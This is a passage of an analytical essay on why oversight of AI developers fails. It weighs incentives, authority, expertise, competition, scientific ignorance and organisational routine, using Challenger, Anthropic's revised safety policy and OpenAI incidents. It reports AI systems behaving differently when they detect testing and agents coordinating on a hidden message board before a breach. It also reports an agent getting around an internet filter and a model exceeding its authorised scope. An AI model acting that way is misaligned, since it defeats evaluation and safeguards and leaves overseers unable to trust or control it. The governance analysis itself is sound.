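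Tripling the cost of getting caught to $150 million would not make disclosure cheaper than hiding, because the expected cost of hiding would still be only $15 million. Reducing the cost of prompt disclosure to $2 million would. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% with the original penalties would also work, because hiding would then cost $25 million on average. When detection is unlikely, leniency towards those who report and better detection can encourage disclosure more than a somewhat larger fine for concealment.

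Leniency would not remove the whole cost of disclosing an incident, because a company damaged by a developer's agents has a fair claim to compensation. A government could remove that cost only by shifting it to the victim or taxpayers. But it could punish late reports more heavily than prompt ones, so that a developer that had already discovered a breach would be worse off if it waited.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. If developers would not grant this voluntarily, the commenter argued, lawmakers should consider requiring investigations of incidents above a set level of severity. Developers could then no longer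 avoid outside scrutiny of those incidents by not inviting investigators.

Even if investigations were compulsory, someone would first have to learn that an incident had occurred. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and the prospect of punishment can discourage such searches, just as a duty to disclose can discourage testing. A reporting law would therefore also have to require monitoring and let a regulator inspect the records, including those that show when staff first learned of an incident.

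## Testing the explanation against its rivals

The four conditions for a check are so broad that every rival explanation of oversight failure fits under at least one of them. If nobody understands a risk, there is no evidence of it. If the overseers have no power, the evidence does not reach anyone able to act. Overseers without expertise cannot verify the evidence they receive, and competition can deter people from acting on it. Knowing which condition failed therefore doesn't settle why it failed.

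The information explanation makes the narrower claim that someone has the evidence but gains little by passing it on, and that overseers cannot obtain or check it without that person's help. To test this, one can ask what would have happened if the overseers had received the evidence in a form they could check, with everything else unchanged. If information was the obstacle, the decision should have been different.

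In the invented model release, the board's safety committee saw one slide on day 25. Suppose it had received the full results on day 12. If it would then have delayed the release, lack of information was the obstacle to oversight, but if it would have approved the release anyway because a competitor was about to launch, the obstacle was something else. The test can mislead when there are two obstacles, since removing one leaves the other in place. Approval despite the full results would therefore show only that lack of information was not the sole obstacle.

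### Overseers without power

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors, think the main problem is that overseers lack authority. In a 2024 article quoted by TIME, they argued that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable", especially when the profits are immense. This view predicts that well-informed overseers will object in time and the developer will go ahead regardless. It also predicts that giving overseers a veto would change decisions even if they learned nothing new.

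Lack of authority can cause lack of information, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, cannot make a developer change a model or stop a release, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. It also cannot compel disclosure, so developers can withdraw its access whenever they like. A law that let the institute demand access to models would give it both authority and information.

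Directors have more power, but the law may not require them to use it for safety. In 2024 Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the company's status as a public benefit corporation gave its board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The directors could put safety ahead of profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue them if they didn't.

### Overseers who cannot judge the evidence

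Rost makes an ambitious version of the argument from expertise. Principal-agent theories usually assume that a principal who could see what the agent was doing would understand it. Rost argues that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, and calls this gap capability asymmetry.

Rost compared six arrangements:

- American courts' use of software to predict whether defendants will reoffend.
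- US regulation of medical devices that use AI.
- The EU's AI Act.
- International nuclear inspections, as an analogy.
- The UK AI Security Institute.
- AI developers' voluntary commitments.

For each arrangement, Rost asked whether it was legitimate, accountable, able to correct or halt a system, open to challenge by the people it affects, run at the right level of government, and resilient under stress. Rost rated each arrangement strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of these six criteria, for 36 ratings in all.

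Disclosure would solve much of the problem with the courts' software. The maker of COMPAS, the best-known program, keeps its method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if they saw it. Frontier models are harder to assess because they can often detect when they are being tested and then behave differently. In research that Rost cites, their detection accuracy approached 80%. Even an evaluator with all of a model's weights and training logs might be unable to tell what the model would do after release.

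If Rost is right, giving overseers more documents will change little, but more skilled overseers may reach different decisions with the same documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach partly fits this, because the investigators had more material than they could read themselves.

Rost's comparison is weaker evidence than the argument behind it. Apart from the nuclear analogy, which is excluded here, medical devices received one rating of strained or failing, the courts' software three, the EU's AI Act three, the UK institute four, and the voluntary commitments six. Strain seems to rise with the systems' capability, but much of that pattern comes from the voluntary commitments. Rost concedes that without those commitments, the remaining four cases would not support even a hypothesis.

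The institutions also differ in age and strength. The US medical regulator dates from 1906 and can order recalls, whereas the voluntary commitments began in 2023 and nobody can enforce them. Rost acknowledges that ordering the cases by institutional maturity would fit about as well. One person made all the ratings, and Rost presents the results as hypotheses for others to test.

Under the voluntary commitments, developers write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results without an independent overseer. This is a problem of authority, so the commitments are also a poor example of missing expertise, even if an overseer would need great skill.

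### Competitors and the profit motive

A fully informed developer may release a risky model because its competitors will release theirs anyway. One Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If this explanation is right, developers will slow down when they have a comfortable lead or when their competitors agree to slow down too, but not because of worse test results alone.

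The argument can apply even to a company that cares only about safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that its model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careless competitor's model has a 4% chance. If customers use only one of the two, the company reduces the risk from 4% to 2% by releasing first. But if the competitor releases its model anyway and people use both, the risk rises to about 6%. The case for going ahead therefore depends on whether a careful company's model replaces a more dangerous one or is used alongside it. Competition may also lead the careful company to spend less on safety, which would raise its model's risk above 2%.

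Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard scholar of corporate governance, sees a deeper problem in the profit motive. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws five lessons from the crisis at OpenAI. One, as Board Agenda reports it, is that even a creative governance structure will struggle to contain that motive. Tallarita wrote that it might be possible to design a structure that could, but "no corporate planner has come up with one".

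Tallarita took the idea from economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the process "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), from the Harvard Law Review, explains how it works in a company with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers $110 for shares worth $100, planning to make the company more profitable and more harmful. A shareholder would give up $30 a share to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But if there is only a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome, refusing to sell is worth $30 × 0.0001, or 0.3 cents, a share to her. She sells for a gain of $10 a share, and so do the others. A board that expects such a bid may adopt the harmful strategy first to keep control.

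Hart and Zingales suggested defences such as shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI had a nonprofit board in 2023, and Anthropic's founders can now outvote any bidder on general matters. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that such defences leave out "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in the company's future profits. They can push a company towards profit without owning voting shares, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft showed when they forced Altman's return.

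Tallarita was writing within weeks of that episode, though, and one defeat doesn't prove that every design will fail. He thought that making safety profitable was the best hope for private governance, but he doubted that any private arrangement could replace government for catastrophic risks.

### When nobody knows

Sometimes the evidence that overseers need does not exist. In a post about its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) gave the example of biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because answering questions differs from helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are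 available.

If scientific ignorance is the main obstacle to oversight, an outsider who reads a developer's internal files will find much the same uncertainty that the developer expresses in public. In that case, better tests would change many decisions, but disclosure would change few.

Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its own doubts were a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to do the same. Incentives may also partly explain the ignorance, since a company decides which tests to pay for. One possible example is that OpenAI had no launch test for flattery before the GPT-4o update.

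### Routine and the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

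In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concludes that the Challenger disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". She began her research believing that managers had suppressed bad news to meet a schedule, but an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents changed her mind. She found that managers had followed the agency's rules in the actions that the official commission had treated as violations.

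Vaughan found that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage that the shuttle's design did not allow, a process she called the normalization of deviance. It worked roughly as follows:

1. After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the O-rings.
2. They looked for a local cause, made a repair and calculated that the seals could tolerate more damage than they had suffered.
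3. The next flights often came back without damage, which seemed to confirm the analysis.
4. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

Pressure to keep to the schedule and budget made it harder to pause flights for long tests. NASA's structure also kept the people who could have intervened from seeing how serious the problem was. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy", which did not require anyone to keep a secret. Senior officials depended on the booster team for technical analysis, and the team believed the risk was acceptable and told them so. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests.

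The same thing happened 17 years later. In her chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan recounts how NASA had long treated damage from falling foam as a maintenance problem. After foam struck the shuttle Columbia at launch in 2003, engineers asked for satellite images. Managers refused because the engineers had not used the proper channels, and asked them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing the crew. NASA had changed its procedures after Challenger, but the safety offices at its centres still got their funding from the programmes they checked.

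If Vaughan's account is right, the staff closest to the work will all know about the warnings and sincerely describe them as minor, and replacing managers or punishing them for concealment will not prevent the next failure. OpenAI's handling of its AI agents before the Hugging Face breach looks somewhat similar, since testing continued after staff had twice noticed the agents' message board. But NASA's engineers came to accept the damage as normal over years, whereas the breach came less than seven weeks after staff first noticed the board. Records of how OpenAI's staff classified each incident at the time would be needed to show that they had come to see such behaviour as normal.

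Routine and incentives partly overlap as explanations. Vaughan thought that production pressure influenced staff "at a prerational level", by affecting what seemed normal to them before they weighed any consequences. If so, an incentive can distort evidence even when everyone who passes the evidence on is honest.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic publicly removed a major safety commitment when version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In the first version, from September 2023, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

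Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for the highest levels were probably impossible for any single company to achieve. One such safeguard was protecting a model's weights against the most capable government hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

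Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also replaces some firm commitments with public goals and requires reports on the company's risks every three to six months. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

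Missing information does little to explain this decision. Critics knew about the change at once, but none of them could block it. The directors seem to have been informed too, since Semafor quotes a board member who defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". If the board understood the change and accepted it, this was not an oversight failure by the definition used here, even if it was a bad decision.

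The company's stated reasons fit scientific ignorance and competition, but they do not prove its motives, because a company protecting its revenue could have given the same reasons. An industry-wide agreement to pause would help distinguish competitive pressure from a desire for revenue. A developer that had kept going only because of its competitors should then be willing to stop, while one that mainly wanted the revenue would look for another reason to continue.

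Information may still have mattered indirectly. Outsiders could read the new policy, but they could not see all the test results that Anthropic found ambiguous. Independent experts with full access might have found the results clearer. If they had instead agreed that the results were ambiguous, the company's call for collective action would have been more persuasive.

### Evidence that did stop something

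OpenAI's decisions later in 2026 are harder to explain by competition. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that run. It then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models whenever they used tools.

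Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report that month, wrote that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had strong competitors and presumably expected to earn money from the model, so it would have released the model if competition always outweighed safety evidence.

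The information explanation predicts these decisions when the people who receive the evidence can check it and have the power to act. But OpenAI's incentives had changed too. After the Hugging Face breach it faced official scrutiny and the prospect of lawsuits, so another incident would have done it much more harm than before. Accounts of what caused the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced the pause to the agent that got around the filter, which would make internal evidence the main cause. The Associated Press linked it to the company's disclosure that agents had probed US government websites, in which case the main cause may have been publicity.

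The June alert, by contrast, had not stopped the tests. Stronger evidence, better escalation or greater outside pressure in September could explain the difference. A pause by management is also self-restraint, so it does not show that an outside overseer with the same evidence could have forced one.

The Medicare breach is a cleaner test, though of a smaller decision. Services Australia had the power to act, could check OpenAI's claim itself and had a strong incentive to protect its data. It took the portal offline within days of reading OpenAI's email.

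### The cases compared

In the table, "met" means that the condition held, and "did not arise" means that an earlier failure prevented anyone from reaching that stage.

*Which of the four conditions failed in the main cases*

| Case, and who could have acted | Evidence existed | It reached them | They could verify it | They gained by acting | Rival that may also fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 (OpenAI's board) | Unclear | Failed | Did not arise | Unclear | Routine |
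| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 (OpenAI's board) | Met | Failed, cause disputed | Did not arise | Unclear | Routine |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 (OpenAI's board) | Met | Met | Disputed | Failed | Authority, profit |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 (OpenAI's managers) | Partly failed | Met | Met | Disputed | Ignorance |
| Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 (Canadian police) | Disputed | Failed | Did not arise | Probably met | Ignorance |
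| Pause pledge, 2026 (Anthropic's board) | Disputed | Probably met | Unclear | Disputed | Competition, ignorance |
| Alert before the Hugging Face breach, 2026 (OpenAI's incident leaders) | Met | Failed | Did not arise | Disputed | Routine |
| Medicare breach, 2026 (Australian government) | Met by August | Failed until September | Met | Met | Routine |
| Pauses and shelved release, 2026 (OpenAI's managers) | Met | Met | Met | Met, reason disputed | No failure |

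In five of the first eight cases, evidence arrived late or never reached someone who could have acted on it, which supports the information explanation. But the public record does not establish in any of the five that someone withheld the evidence for personal or commercial gain. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege something close to this, which OpenAI denies. The cases are therefore better evidence that information fails to reach the right people than that incentives are the reason.

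### Leaked cases and guessed motives

The public can study only the failures it hears about, and some kinds are more likely to become public than others. Suppose companies concealed evidence in 50 of 100 oversight failures and overseers misunderstood it in the other 50. Employees who see concealment may leak it, so 40% of those cases become public. Only 10% of the misunderstandings do, because there is less to leak when nobody realises that an overseer has misunderstood something. The public then knows of 20 cases of concealment and 5 of misunderstanding, so concealment appears to cause 80% of failures when it causes half.

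The bias can also work in the opposite direction. The most successful concealment never becomes public, and neither do many cases in which an evaluator found a fault and the developer quietly fixed it. A regulator could reduce this bias by examining a random sample of all releases.

Motives are even easier to get wrong, because an observer who knows how a decision turned out can usually find someone who stood to gain from it. Vaughan writes that scholars have often assumed that organisations weigh the costs and benefits before breaking rules, but have seldom tested this assumption. She cites Grabosky, who studied 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies and found evidence of careful weighing in only two.

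Those were public organisations, whose staff had no shares to protect, so calculation may be more common at AI developers. Vaughan also mentions the Ford Pinto. Ford's executives had compared, in writing, the cost of redesigning the car with a sum of money for the lives the redesign would save. Documents like this, written before the outcome, are much better evidence of motive than the outcome itself.

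### What would count against the explanation

The explanation predicts nothing if an analyst can fit it to any outcome afterwards. If a developer stops a release, she can say that all four conditions held, and if the release goes ahead, she can always find one that failed. To avoid this, she would have to record before the decision who had the evidence, who could verify it and what each person stood to gain, counting only things like pay, shares and job security. She would then have to predict the decision and count a wrong prediction against the explanation.

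Several observations would count against the information explanation:

- Directors who receive full test results early, can have the tests repeated and cannot lose their seats approve risky releases as often as other directors do. This would favour competition or scientific ignorance.
- Evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays report the same findings as those it hires. The Gujarat experiment found the opposite for pollution, but nobody has run one like it for AI.
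- Staff whose pay does not depend on launches are no more likely to pass on a warning than colleagues with large bonuses. This would fit Vaughan's account of routine.
- Developers are as quick to warn victims who have noticed nothing as they are to contact those who already know of an intrusion.
- When a court or regulator opens a developer's files, it finds no important evidence that the company had left out of its reports. This would suggest that outsiders already knew about as much as insiders did.

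California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce the last kind of observation if the state obtains the company's internal records and the court lets the public see them. The records would show what OpenAI's staff believed about the risks before anyone knew how events would turn out. They would not settle the question for the whole industry, because they cover only one company, and a company being sued over serious incidents is not a random selection.
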